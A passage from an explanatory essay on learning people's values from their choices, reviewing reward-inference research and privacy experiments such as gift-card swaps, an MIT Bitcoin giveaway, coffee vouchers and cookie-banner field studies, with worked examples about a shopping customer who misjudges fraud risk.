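The researchers also tested this with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the flights into one imitation of a human player, then shifted the learner's model of the player in small steps from near-perfect play towards that imitation. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the estimate.

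This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve a model of people, but they can't use it to measure how good their current model is, because D depends on the person's true values, which the learner can't observe. In the customer's case D is large, because with her true weight of 1 the model predicts that she will almost never accept $3. No test on her past choices would reveal this, since a weight of 0.2 fits them perfectly.

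### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, and never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

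The researchers simulated several versions of this mistake in gridworlds with patches of lava, using 24 cases of each. The expected loss is zero if the person would have made the same choice from her real options as from the learner's list, and the learner is as likely to list too many options as too few. The average loss was 0.23 when the learner listed everything the person could do, plus a better option that she didn't have. It rose to 2.06, about what reaching the goal was worth, when the learner also left out some of her real options. The largest single loss was 24.7.

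The average was so much higher because the person's choice could then be the worst option on the learner's list, which led the learner to infer that she wanted the opposite of what she did. A complete list usually prevents this because it also contains the options she rejected, so the researchers suggest listing too many options rather than too few. But this protection works only if she had at least two options. If the "decline" button on a consent screen is broken, "accept" is her only option and also the worse of the two on the learner's list. Recording which buttons worked would be safer for screens like this.

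### Adjusting the noise setting

A simpler remedy keeps the noisily rational model and adjusts β, which sets how reliably people choose the better option. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues fitted a separate β to each type of feedback, since comparing two routes is easier than steering along one. They first gave a simulated person known goals and measured how well she pursued them, then used the resulting β to learn goals that the learner hadn't been told.

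Fitting β this way worked better than setting it to 1 for short-sighted people and for people who cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because no single β described their behaviour across different goals. Even where it helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

Guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option that is worse by one unit. With β = 1, the model assigns this choice a 27% chance, so it is only weak evidence against her true values. With β = 10, the chance is about one in 22,000, so one such mistake nearly rules out her true values. The best type of question also depends on β, since demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when they weren't.

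Ghosal and colleagues confirmed some of this with seven real users, who gave comparisons and demonstrations for five assigned goals in a gridworld with slippery squares. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which the users found easy. Seven people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit elsewhere. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has since described six types of feedback, including ratings and corrections, in the same choice-based scheme.

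For the shopping customer, adjusting β would at best stop the assistant from learning the wrong thing. Suppose we know that her weight is 1 and calibrate β on the offers of $1, $3, $5 and $12 from the earlier example, while still assuming that she knows the odds. The best-fitting β is zero, which means the model treats her choices as random. An assistant with that setting would learn nothing from them and keep its initial guess about how much she minds fraud, which is better than confidently learning a weight of 0.2.

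### Inattentive people and people who are still learning

More recent work models particular causes of error in more detail. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. A driver might leave out ice, just as an app user might leave out the clause on data resale. Their program is designed to infer from a person's driving what she tends to overlook.

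In a toy driving world, drivers lost 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, and ice could make the car slip. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and gave the program 125 trips from each. It estimated their habits well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers inclined to overlook parked cars usually took them into account, so the habit had little effect on their behaviour.

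Banerjee and colleagues also tried ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on a driver who tended to overlook ice. They let the model include a bonus for driving on ice, as if she liked it, but it still couldn't reproduce her driving. She crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Researchers can at least tell from such a poor fit that the model is wrong, which they could never tell from the shopping customer's choices.

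The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from a public dataset of real driving, where 12 minutes of simulated driving per person was enough to estimate the habits of 215 drivers. But the researchers gave the program the drivers' preferences, so it had to estimate only their biases. They also generated the driving with the same model of attention that the program fitted. Banerjee and colleagues call for tests on human behaviour and for methods that infer values and attention together.

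*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, published in May 2026, consists of proofs about people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. The results depend on how she learns. If we know only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, a recommender can do nearly as well as she does by repeating her last choice. But no method can guarantee to learn how much she values the other genres. If she always picks thrillers, she may dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally and not bother to switch.

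A learner can do better if she is noisily rational and her estimates of each option approach the truth. She then sometimes keeps choosing other genres, and the learner can infer their values from how often she picks each one. For instance, if she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, then with β = 1 thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.7 units more to her than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) = 1.1 more than westerns. The researchers prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and has tried every option. They conjecture, but have not proved, similar guarantees for how closely a learner could match her choice probabilities.

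This would not correct the shopping customer's mistake. She gets so little feedback on her data terms that her estimate of the risk may never approach the truth. The method would then recover only what each offer seems to be worth to her.

### From simulated biases to real ones

Chan and colleagues give two reasons for not running such tests on real people. Researchers can't assign someone a bias, because people have a mixture of them, including some that nobody has discovered. Researchers also have no independent record of a person's values to check the method's results against. If they ask her what she wants and her answer is biased, the error may go unnoticed.

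Simulations are good at showing how a learning method can fail. One simulated driver is enough to prove that assuming noisy rationality can do worse than learning nothing. The methods' scores are much less informative, because they depend on which biases the researchers included and how strong they made them. An average over twelve simulated people also weights them equally, but nobody knows how common each type is among people who click on consent screens.

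The biases in these tests are also the ones that are easy to simulate in a gridworld. Shah and colleagues considered the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they come easily to mind, but found no obvious way to reproduce it there because it depends heavily on context. They used simple over- and underconfidence instead. Availability may matter more for privacy than any bias they simulated, since people's fear of fraud probably depends on whether they have heard of a case.

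The Lunar Lander players and the seven gridworld users had real biases, and the researchers knew the participants' goals because they had assigned them. A similar experiment could more closely resemble choices about privacy. Participants could accept or refuse small payments that carry a risk of losing some of their winnings, with only half of the participants knowing the odds. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, regardless of how a person values money. The researcher would then know both the participants' values and the true risk, and could check whether a learning method wrongly infers that people who don't know the odds don't mind the loss. The experiment still couldn't measure how much people mind a stranger knowing where they live, because a researcher can't assign them that value.

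## Experiments on giving up personal data

Economists who study privacy mostly run experiments that offer people money or other rewards for their real data. They can't see how much a participant values privacy, but they can change one detail of the offer and check whether her apparent values change. These values often do change, and researchers disagree about why.

### Gift cards in a shopping mall

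In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein ran a field experiment with shoppers. According to a summary by the security company Kaspersky, they had people at a mall near Pittsburgh fill in a survey that was irrelevant to the study. They then gave some shoppers a $10 gift card and others a $12 card, and said that they would track purchases made with the $12 card. Finally, they told each shopper about the other card and offered to swap.

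Avoiding tracking always cost $2. But a shopper who started with the $10 card decided whether to accept $2 for privacy she already had, while one who started with the $12 card decided whether to pay $2 for privacy she lacked. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to give something up, and willingness to pay is the most she would pay to get it. If the two are equal, she should end up with the same card whichever one she starts with.

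Acquisti and colleagues found that the amount people would accept to give up their privacy differed markedly from the amount they would pay to protect it. In the January 2026 law article *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone reports that willingness to accept was on average 5.47 times willingness to pay, compared with a typical ratio of 2.92 for other goods. At a ratio of 5.47, someone who would pay $1 to stop tracking would want $5.47 to allow it.

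The order of the cards also mattered. Cofone reports that when shoppers chose freely between the cards, 57.8% took the tracked card if the $10 card was listed first, and 73.3% took it if the $12 card was listed first. Under the noisily rational model, the chance of taking the tracked card is σ(β · (2 − v)), where v is the dollar value of avoiding tracking. With β = 1, v is $1.69 when the $10 card is first and $0.99 when the $12 card is first. A learner that doesn't record the order could wrongly infer from this gap that two groups of people have different values.

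A learner should also record which option people started with. A shopper who accepts $2 to give up privacy she already had has given fairly strong evidence that she values it little, or thinks she does. A shopper who keeps the tracked card has shown only that she wouldn't pay $2 to avoid tracking, and she might have refused $2 to accept tracking if she had started with an untracked card. The same problem affects cookie banners, where the website decides which setting visitors start with.

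### Pizza, wallets and reassurance

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) studied a 2014 Bitcoin giveaway at MIT. A student club offered $100 in Bitcoin to each of 4,494 undergraduates, and 3,108 signed up for a digital wallet to hold it. During sign-up, they rated how much they cared whether their peers, the wallet company or the government could trace their payments. They then made several choices that affected their privacy.

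One of these choices was whether to share their friends' email addresses. The organisers asked every student to list five friends, and offered a random half of the students a pizza for listing three friends to share it with. Students who wanted to protect their friends could enter invalid addresses. Among the 1,543 students who answered both questions, about 5% gave only invalid addresses when no pizza was offered, and 2.5% did so when one was. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the offer in much the same way as the others.

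Athey and colleagues conclude that people who say they care about privacy will easily give up private data for a small incentive. But about 95% of these students had already supplied at least one valid address without an incentive, so the pizza changed the behaviour of only about 40 people. The wording of the two questions also differed. One asked for friends whose Bitcoin addresses the student would like to know, and the other asked for friends to eat with, which gave students another reason to name real people. The researchers checked the email addresses against MIT's online directory, so students mainly disclosed who their friends were. Much of the privacy at stake was also the friends', and a learner shouldn't infer how much someone values her own privacy from what she does with her friends' data.

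The organisers also varied the order in which the wallets appeared on the page and how much information students saw about them, neither of which changed anyone's reward. Small differences in the effort of finding a wallet strongly affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences, even when the page explained the privacy consequences.

The other was a text about encryption software, shown to half the students. The software protects messages between two people and was irrelevant to the choices that followed. Athey and colleagues expected the text to draw attention to privacy and make students more careful. They looked at whether students mixed their coins with other people's to make payments harder to trace, withheld their phone number and home address from the wallet company, and kept the wallet separate from their bank account. Students who saw the text did less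 to avoid surveillance, possibly because it gave them an illusion of protection.

If that is the reason, the text lowered the perceived cost of disclosure without changing the true cost. Suppose a similar message halves the shopping customer's perceived cost, from $2 to $1. Her break-even price falls to $1, and a learner given the true cost of $10 will lower its estimate of her weight on harm from 0.2 to 0.1. A company could make its customers appear to care less about privacy just by reassuring them.

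Athey and colleagues say that their results support two opposite policies. Small incentives and inconveniences may push people away from what they really want, in which case they need more protection than a notice and a choice. Or people may say they want privacy only when they give up nothing by saying so, in which case their behaviour is the better guide. The wallet results fit either reading, since students who hardly cared about the differences might well take whichever wallet was easiest to find. Indifference explains the encryption result less well, because someone who didn't care about surveillance would have little reason to respond to reassurance about it.

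### Temptation or uncertainty

In *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, Svirsky (2018) gives the two most common explanations for the privacy paradox. Either people's actions show their real preferences, or people are unaware of the privacy they lose. The customer's assistant could safely accept similar offers for her if her actions show her real preferences, but not if she is unaware of what she loses.

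In 2004, Acquisti proposed present bias as a further explanation. People plan to give up their data only for a high reward, but they accept a small one when it is available immediately, because the harm is still far off. Suppose the customer knows that the expected harm is $10 and cares about all of it, but gives everything in the future half weight. A $6 offer paid today is worth 6 − 5 = $1 to her, so she accepts. If the same offer paid out next month, it would be worth 3 − 5 = −$2, and she would refuse. Present bias alone would explain her break-even price of $2 only if she gave the future a fifth of its proper weight.

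If present bias may be affecting people's choices, a learner should look at what they choose when the reward is delayed as well as the privacy harm. An assistant could ask a customer in advance which offers to refuse and then hold her to her answer.

Cofone argues that uncertainty can produce the same pattern without any bias. Economists have known since the 1990s that a person who doesn't know how risky it is to wait may look impatient. Suppose a firm offers someone $100 now or $150 in a year. She thinks it equally likely that the firm is certain to survive or that it has an 80% chance of failing each year. The $150 then has a 60% chance of arriving, so it is worth $90 to her, and she takes the $100. If the firm delays both payments by a year, the $100 has a 60% chance of arriving and the $150 a 52% chance. They are worth $60 and $78 to her, so she prefers the $150.

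This looks like present bias, but she will stick to her plan. If the firm is still in business a year later, it is probably sound and the $150 is worth $130 to her, so she keeps waiting. A present-biased person might give in and take the $100.

With privacy, the uncertain event is a harm instead of a reward. Cofone argues that people give a vague future harm little weight next to a definite nuisance now, such as reading a privacy policy. This doesn't follow from the arithmetic about rewards. A customer who thinks the chance of fraud is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should act as if it were 5%, unless she has a reason to lean towards the lower figure. Cofone suggests that people may lean that way because they take the absence of harm so far as a sign that none will come.

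Cofone distinguishes the two explanations by what people will pay for. Someone who expects to be tempted will pay to commit herself in advance, while someone who is uncertain will pay to delay the decision until she knows more. Suppose the customer thinks a sale of her data will cost her either nothing or $5, with equal probability. She expects to lose $2.50, so she accepts $3. If she could find out first, she would accept only in the harmless case, and her expected gain would rise from $0.50 to $1.50. She should therefore pay up to $1 to decide later. For a customer like this, an assistant should treat the acceptance as provisional, make sure she can withdraw it, and ask again when it learns more about the risk.

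### A test with coffee vouchers

Cofone recruited 357 people through an online survey company and offered each of them a Starbucks voucher. A private voucher was worth $5. A public one was worth $7, but Cofone would put the person's name and favourite drink on a website. Participants could choose at once, or wait a week for an email with more details about the website and then choose. The vouchers arrived on the same later date either way. For one group waiting cost a dollar, and for another deciding at once did:

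| Group | Vouchers if they decide now | Vouchers if they wait | Chose private now | Chose public now | Chose to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing is free (119 people) | $5 or $7 | $5 or $7 | 30 (25%) | 63 (53%) | 26 (22%) |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | $5 or $7 | $4 or $6 | 24 (20%) | 77 (65%) | 17 (14%) |
| Deciding now costs $1 (120 people) | $4 or $6 | $5 or $7 | 12 (10%) | 35 (29%) | 73 (61%) |

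The share who waited fell from 22% to 14% when waiting cost a dollar, a change small enough to be due to chance. It rose from 22% to 61% when deciding immediately cost a dollar, which was far too large a change to be due to chance. Cofone concludes that participants valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty is the main reason people give so little weight to future privacy.

The jump to 61% is weak evidence for this, because those who waited got a dollar more. Someone who had already settled on the public voucher and had no interest in the website would still wait, to collect $7 instead of $6. The group that could wait for free is a better measure of how much people wanted flexibility, and 78% of that group turned it down. This also helps explain why the two shifts differ so much in size. A charge for waiting can change the minds of only the 22% who would wait for free,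 while a charge for deciding now can change the minds of the other 78%. About a third of the first group switched, and about half of the second.

If we count everyone who gave up a dollar to get the timing they preferred, 47 of 120 people paid to decide now and only 17 of 118 paid to decide later, which reverses Cofone's ranking. Cofone counts only 12 of the 47 as paying for commitment, because the other 35 took the public voucher and so were not protecting their privacy. That is reasonable, but a gap between 12 and 17 people would arise by chance about three times in ten. The 35 also show that many people will pay a dollar just to be done with a survey, and some of the 12 may have done the same.

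One pattern in the table does count against temptation as an explanation. People who feared giving in later should have been especially keen to secure the private voucher. But when deciding now cost a dollar, the share who immediately chose the private voucher fell by 60%, while the share who immediately chose the public one fell by 45%. So there is no sign that people who wanted privacy were more eager to commit early.

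However, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting temptation. Even people who waited made their choice about a week before any voucher arrived, so nobody had to resist an immediate reward. And people who don't foresee their own temptation, like the naive Alice who ended up at the doughnut shop, wouldn't pay for commitment. The survey had also promised a gift card of $6 or $9 at the start, so participants who then saw lower amounts may have been wary of waiting for another email. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether temptation or uncertainty explains the customer's choice, particularly since she gets her two-dollar discount immediately.

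Cofone has other arguments for uncertainty. People who try to diet or stop smoking often promise themselves to change and then fail, but social network users rarely describe their sharing that way. They usually complain that a company used their data in a way they hadn't foreseen. People also choose more protective websites when privacy information is easy to see. Cofone calls the comparison with dieters casual evidence, but it fits legal scholar Daniel Solove's argument that the privacy paradox is an illusion.

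### Known and unknown leak risks

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) varied uncertainty directly in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. In their experiment, 610 people chose between two baskets of products in a simulated online shop. The standard basket paid 20 coins and the AI-personalised basket paid 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. Participants who chose the personalised basket had to share personal data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more for another product.

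Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. Others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, which economists call ambiguity. In a neutral version, participants also shared their data, but any surcharge came from a lottery instead of a leak. The possible gains and losses were the same, so a difference between the versions should reflect how people feel about leaks.

| What participants knew about the chance of a surcharge | Neutral lottery | Leak of answers about preferences | Leak of age, gender and income |
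|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 50% chose the AI | About 50% | About 50% |
| Between 10% and 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

A possible leak of personal data deterred people no more than a lottery did when the risk was known, but it deterred many more people when the risk was ambiguous. A general dislike of ambiguity can't explain this, because the ambiguous lottery didn't deter people.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that ambiguity makes people pessimistic. The personalised basket pays 15 coins more. If the chance of a leak is 30%, the expected surcharge is 9 coins, so someone would refuse only if avoiding the threat of a leak were worth at least 6 coins, or 12 cents, to her. If she assumes the worst, a 50% chance, the expected surcharge is 15 coins and any dislike of leaks is enough to make her refuse. But about half the participants refused even the known lottery, so many of them were probably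 close to indifferent, and general pessimism should have led some of them to refuse the ambiguous lottery too. It seems more likely that people assume the worst about leaks in particular.

Each of the six groups had only about 100 people, and the result for preference data was barely significant. The leak was also artificial, since only an algorithm saw the data. People might react more strongly if other humans could see it.

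Cofone argues that vague risks lead people to disclose personal data, but in Erlei and colleagues' experiment vagueness led them to refuse. One possible reason is that Erlei and colleagues told every participant that a leak could happen and what it would cost. The shopping customer never opened the terms, so she may not have thought about the risk. If so, a vague warning could make her refuse offers that she would accept if she knew the exact odds. A learner should therefore record what people were told as well as what they chose. It should treat refusals after a vague warning as cautiously as acceptances after no warning.

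The experiment also shows that accepting a risk may reveal little about how much someone minds it. In a second round, participants could bid for a label that removed the risk of a leak, or of the lottery surcharge. The label could save them 15 coins at most, since they could always take the standard basket. People who had chosen the AI bid 17.7 coins on average and those who had refused it bid 13.6, although a learner would infer from their choices that the first group minded the risk less. Bids were similar in the neutral version, so the difference was not mainly about privacy. Perhaps people who like personalisation will also pay more to have it without worry.

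People whose data leaked in the first round were also much more likely to choose the AI in the second. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have become used to leaks or resigned to them. But only people who chose the AI in the first round could have their data leaked, and these people probably liked it more to begin with. An assistant could make the same mistake if it saw someone keep using an app after a breach and inferred that she doesn't mind breaches.

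### Privacy for its own sake

The explanations so far concern what people expect to happen to their data, but people may also value privacy for its own sake. Lin calls this an intrinsic preference, and calls the wish to avoid an economic loss an instrumental one. In this model, a person shares her data if

payment > intrinsic cost + expected loss from what the data reveals

To measure the two separately, Lin first had people complete a market research survey with questions about their income, children and other personal details. They then learned that a smartwatch company wanted the answers. They could choose which ones to share, and in most groups each shared answer raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. For some participants, the reward was the same whatever their answers were, so any reluctance to share had to be intrinsic. For others, the reward was higher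 if the data showed that they were well off or likely to buy a digital device soon, which gave the rest of this group a financial reason to hide those answers. The final sample contained 2,583 people.

Here are the results for participants whose reward didn't depend on their answers, with Lin's estimates of what it would take to make people share:

| Answer | Shared it for nothing | Shared it for a reward | Estimated average price |
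|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 70% | $0.14 |
| Age | 47% | 68% | $0.26 |
| Household income | 36% | 56% | $1.87 |
| Plans to buy a device | 43% | 54% | $1.83 |
| Children | 29% | 53% | $2.37 |

The reward was worth about 33 cents per answer on average, and more than half of the people who were offered one shared the answer about their children. Yet Lin estimates that a typical person would want about $2 for it. The estimated prices look too high because the model has a separate term for the effect of offering any reward at all, however small. A learner without this term would estimate from the same choices that half of the participants would sell the information for about 33 cents. Part of the pizza's effect at MIT may also have come from offering any reward at all.

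The prices people put on their data also varied widely. Lin estimates that a company would have to pay $3.82 per person to get income data from 97.5% of people, about twice the average price. Wealthier participants had stronger intrinsic objections to sharing their income, even though some of them could earn more by revealing it. If a company assumed that people hide only what would hurt them, it would wrongly conclude that those who kept their income private were poor.

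Participants seemed to understand the financial consequences. Each step up in income or buying plans raised the chance of winning by two percentage points. In the model's estimates, participants acted as if the increase were 2.1 points for income and 1.9 for buying plans. These estimates are imprecise, with plausible values from near zero to about four points. Lin also explained the payment scheme in plain language, which the shopping customer's data terms almost certainly don't do.

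If the customer's reluctance is intrinsic and she accepts $3, a learner can infer that keeping this information private is worth less than $3 to her. The learner shouldn't apply that price to other information, since people wanted about seventeen times as much for the answer about their children as for their gender. If her reluctance is instrumental, the price depends on who gets the data and what they will do with it, so the learner should recalculate it when either changes.

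But Lin's division doesn't quite match the one a learner needs. Lin counts a general worry about misuse, such as identity theft, as intrinsic if it is unrelated to the company's stated purpose. The customer's fear of fraud would count as intrinsic, although it rests on a belief that could be wrong. A learner that treated all of Lin's intrinsic preferences as fixed values would preserve some of the customer's mistakes.

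### Whether privacy choices are consistent

People may have no stable privacy preferences to learn, since starting points and layout affect their choices so much. Lee and Weber (2025) tested this in *Revealed Privacy Preferences* with a more general version of Samuelson's consistency rule. According to the online appendix, each participant had two personal reports, an intelligence score and a body composition measurement, both with her name and photograph. She chose how many strangers, from 0 to 100, could see each report. In 16 of the decisions, showing one report to fewer strangers meant showing the other to more, at a rate that varied between decisions.

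Suppose a participant wants few people to see her data. She chooses to have 10 people see her intelligence score and 40 see her body report, rather than 30 and 20. Later she chooses 30 and 20 over 10 and 30. These choices are inconsistent, because she had already preferred 10 and 40 to 30 and 20, and 10 and 30 is better by her own standards than 10 and 40.

Lee and Weber found that 63% of participants chose consistently, about the same share as in studies of other kinds of decisions. In a follow-up described in their appendix, 94 people divided losses of money between two accounts, and only about 44% were fully consistent. So trading one kind of privacy for another doesn't seem unusually hard.

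Participants found it harder to put a price on privacy. They named the lowest price, up to 40 Swiss francs, at which they would let a given number of strangers see each report. The computer then drew a random price, and the sale went ahead if that price was at least as high as theirs, so they had no reason to misstate their own. Only a third of participants were consistent both in choosing viewers and in setting prices, according to Lee and Weber. Those who had been inconsistent about viewers also made costlier mistakes with prices. This is a problem for an assistant that learns from paid offers, which might do better to ask which of two kinds of data the customer would rather keep private.

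A consistent choice can still be wrong. The shopping customer could pass all of these tests if she made the same mistake about fraud each time.

Lee and Weber also compared the choices with everyday behaviour, and paid participants for verifiable answers. People who had wanted many viewers for their reports also shared more publicly on social networks. But they were no more likely than others to trade data for money or services, for example by joining store loyalty schemes or letting apps see their location. This group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, an assistant that sees a user post holiday photographs publicly shouldn't assume that she would sell her location history to a shop.

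## Field experiments on cookie consent

Many people answer cookie banners every week. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep the site working, while others let advertisers follow the visitor from one site to another. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied how the design of these banners affects what people agree to while they browse. They also asked people what they thought the buttons did, which is information that a system that learns values from people's choices usually lacks.

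### Six versions of a banner

Farronato and colleagues recruited Chrome users in the United States through an online research panel and had them install a browser extension called Cookie Manager. When a participant first visited a site, the extension could show one of six banners, chosen at random. It replaced any banner of the site's own and passed the participant's choice on to the site where technically possible. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, ranging from Facebook and Amazon to little-known shops, and then browsed as usual for a week. The final sample contained 563 people.

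Every banner had an X in the corner, so people could close it without choosing. The neutral banner offered settings, "accept all" and "reject all", in that order. Participants who saw it accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in everyday browsing. The table shows everyday browsing, with each design's estimated effect added to the neutral shares:

| What the first screen offered, in order | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
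|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, accept, reject (neutral) | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| Accept, settings | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| Reject, settings | 18% | 23% | 52% |
| Accept, reject, settings | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| Reject, accept, settings | 61% | 16% | 20% |
| Accept, reject, settings, with the last two in grey | 64% | 12% | 20% |

Moving an option behind the settings button had by far the largest effect. On the assigned sites, hiding "reject" lowered rejections from 24% to about 6%. Changing the order or colour of the buttons moved the shares by at most about four percentage points. Sylwestrzak (2026), in *The Behavioural Implementation of Privacy Regulation*, likewise concludes from consent screens in Poland, France and the Netherlands that how hard it is to refuse depends on how the screen presents the option as well as on whether it exists.

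A learner that ignored the layout would badly misjudge these people's preferences. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, choices on the neutral banner imply that accepting is worth ln(61/14) = 1.5 units more than rejecting. The figure rises to about 2.7 when "reject" is hidden and falls to −0.2 when "accept" is hidden. The extension chose a design separately for each site, so the same group of people would seem to like tracking a lot on some sites and slightly dislike it on others.

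The designs also made people look less consistent. Farronato and colleagues report that the share of participants who varied their choices across sites rose from 30.8% to 68.9% when the design varied too. Part of this increase may come from people having more chances to vary, because if the lower figure covers only neutral banners, each person had about seven chances instead of about 42. But a learner given only the 68.9% figure would probably infer that most people judge each site separately, when many were reacting to the banner design.

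### What a closed banner means

Closing the banner was the second most common response in everyday browsing. Most American websites treat a closed banner as acceptance, but 52.2% of all participants believed that closing it rejects cookies, and 21.7% believed that it accepts them. Excluding the roughly 14% who never answered the question, about 61% mistakenly believed that closing the banner rejects cookies.

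Suppose a user dislikes tracking and thinks that clicking the X on a cookie banner refuses it. Out of ten banners, she closes six and clicks "reject" on four, intending to refuse tracking every time. A learner that correctly counts closing the banner as acceptance on American sites records six acceptances and four rejections, and infers that tracking is worth ln(6/4) ≈ 0.4 units more to her than no tracking. It gets her values wrong because it interprets her clicks by what the X does instead of what she thinks it does.

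Several results suggest that people often close banners to refuse cookies. Participants who said they had rejected cookies for privacy reasons, or because they distrusted a site, closed banners 8 to 9 percentage points more often than others, but didn't click "reject" significantly more often. People also accepted cookies less often on adult, political and government sites. On these sites, they tended to switch more to closing the banner than to clicking "reject", according to slides from a conference talk, *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2026). A learner that counted closed banners as consent would therefore make many of its mistakes on the sites where people are most cautious.

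Farronato and colleagues used people's beliefs to interpret cases where they closed the banner, and estimate that people meant to accept cookies in 62% of choices in everyday browsing and to reject them in 30%. If choices were classified only by which sites ended up with permission under the neutral banner, 83% would count as acceptances.

Treating every closed banner as a refusal would be wrong too, because about a fifth of participants thought closing one meant consenting. Others may just have wanted to read the page. Participants closed more banners as the week went on, but showing banners more often made no detectable difference. The study therefore doesn't show the fatigue that people might feel when they repeatedly approve software prompts. An assistant could resolve most of the ambiguity by asking its user once what she thinks closing a banner does.

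### Putting the false belief into the model

To estimate how much each kind of banner helps or harms people, Farronato and colleagues fitted a version of the noisily rational model in which closing a banner is worth

perceived value of closing = ρ·θ + κ

Here θ is the value of accepting all cookies compared with rejecting them, ρ is the probability the user assigns to closing the banner being treated as acceptance, and κ measures how easy or annoying the banner is to close. On a site that treats closing as acceptance, the real value of closing is θ + κ, so the user has misjudged it by (1 − ρ)·θ. The researchers use Train's correction to count this gap whenever she is likely to close a banner.

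The model sorts users into three groups: acceptors (45% of users, θ = 2.66), rejectors (18%, θ = −4.96) and discerners (37%, θ = 1.21), who are more willing to adjust settings. A rejector who is wrongly certain that closing the banner refuses cookies loses 4.96 units each time she closes one, or about 9 cents per site at the study's exchange rate. An acceptor with the same false belief ends up allowing cookies, which she prefers anyway.

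Farronato and colleagues derived the exchange rate from time. Opening the settings menu took about four extra seconds, which they valued using each participant's household income. They then compared that amount with how strongly the extra click deterred people. Every dollar figure depends on this conversion because the main experiment never measured what people would pay for privacy.

In describing the model, Farronato and colleagues swap the two belief shares, so that 52% of users appear to think that closing the banner accepts cookies. This is probably a slip in the text that did not affect the calculation, because the published results for acceptors and rejectors follow from the published parameters only with the original shares.

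Here are the estimates in dollars per user per week. Only the differences between rows mean anything, because the model sets the value of rejecting cookies at zero for convenience:

| Policy | All users | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing accepts (common in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing rejects (the EU norm) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
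| Neutral banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts, and everyone knows it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
| One choice for the whole browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

Replacing the common American cookie banner with a neutral one is worth about 60 cents a week to users on average, and making the default clear adds another 24 cents. Users who reject cookies gain the most from both changes.

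### Whether "accept all" is the best default

Farronato and colleagues conclude that the best banner shows every option and treats closing the banner as acceptance. It beats the European norm by only 7 cents a week, and their table gives no margin of error. Rejectors lose about a dollar a week under the "accept" default, while everyone else gains about 30 cents. If rejectors made up 23% of users instead of 18%, the two defaults would be about equal.

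The true share could easily be that high. Participants had agreed to install an extension that recorded their browsing, which many people who hate tracking would refuse to do. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the paper, describes a follow-up survey that found similar attitudes to privacy among other Americans and Europeans. This is only partly reassuring, because all the respondents came from the same research panel.

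Harms that people don't foresee could also change the ranking. A typical participant visited about 53 sites a week. If she closed 22% of the banners, the default would decide what happened on about 12 sites. Seven cents spread over 12 sites is about half a cent per site. If tracking did slightly more harm than that on each site, and users hadn't accounted for it, "reject" would be the better default.

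The case for the "accept" default is stronger if everyone knows about it. With the same parameters, its lead would grow to roughly 20 cents, because rejectors would stop closing banners by mistake. But a website owner who wants data has little reason to tell them about the default.

### Beliefs about tracking itself

The model corrects people's beliefs about the X and removes the influence of button order and colour, but it doesn't correct their beliefs about what tracking leads to. Lin explicitly assumes that choices are a guide to welfare when the banner is neutral and people know the default. So if someone accepts because she badly underestimates the harm from tracking, the model counts her acceptance as a benefit. This is the same problem as with the shopping customer, because θ combines how much a person minds harm with how much of it she expects.

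Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that people may lack other information, but they have some evidence that participants understood the basic tradeoff. Fewer than 4% said they were unsure what cookies do, and over 75% named a downside of sharing data, such as lost privacy, security risks or more advertising. However, people can name a risk and still misjudge its probability, as the shopping customer did when she was wrong about the probability of fraud by a factor of five.

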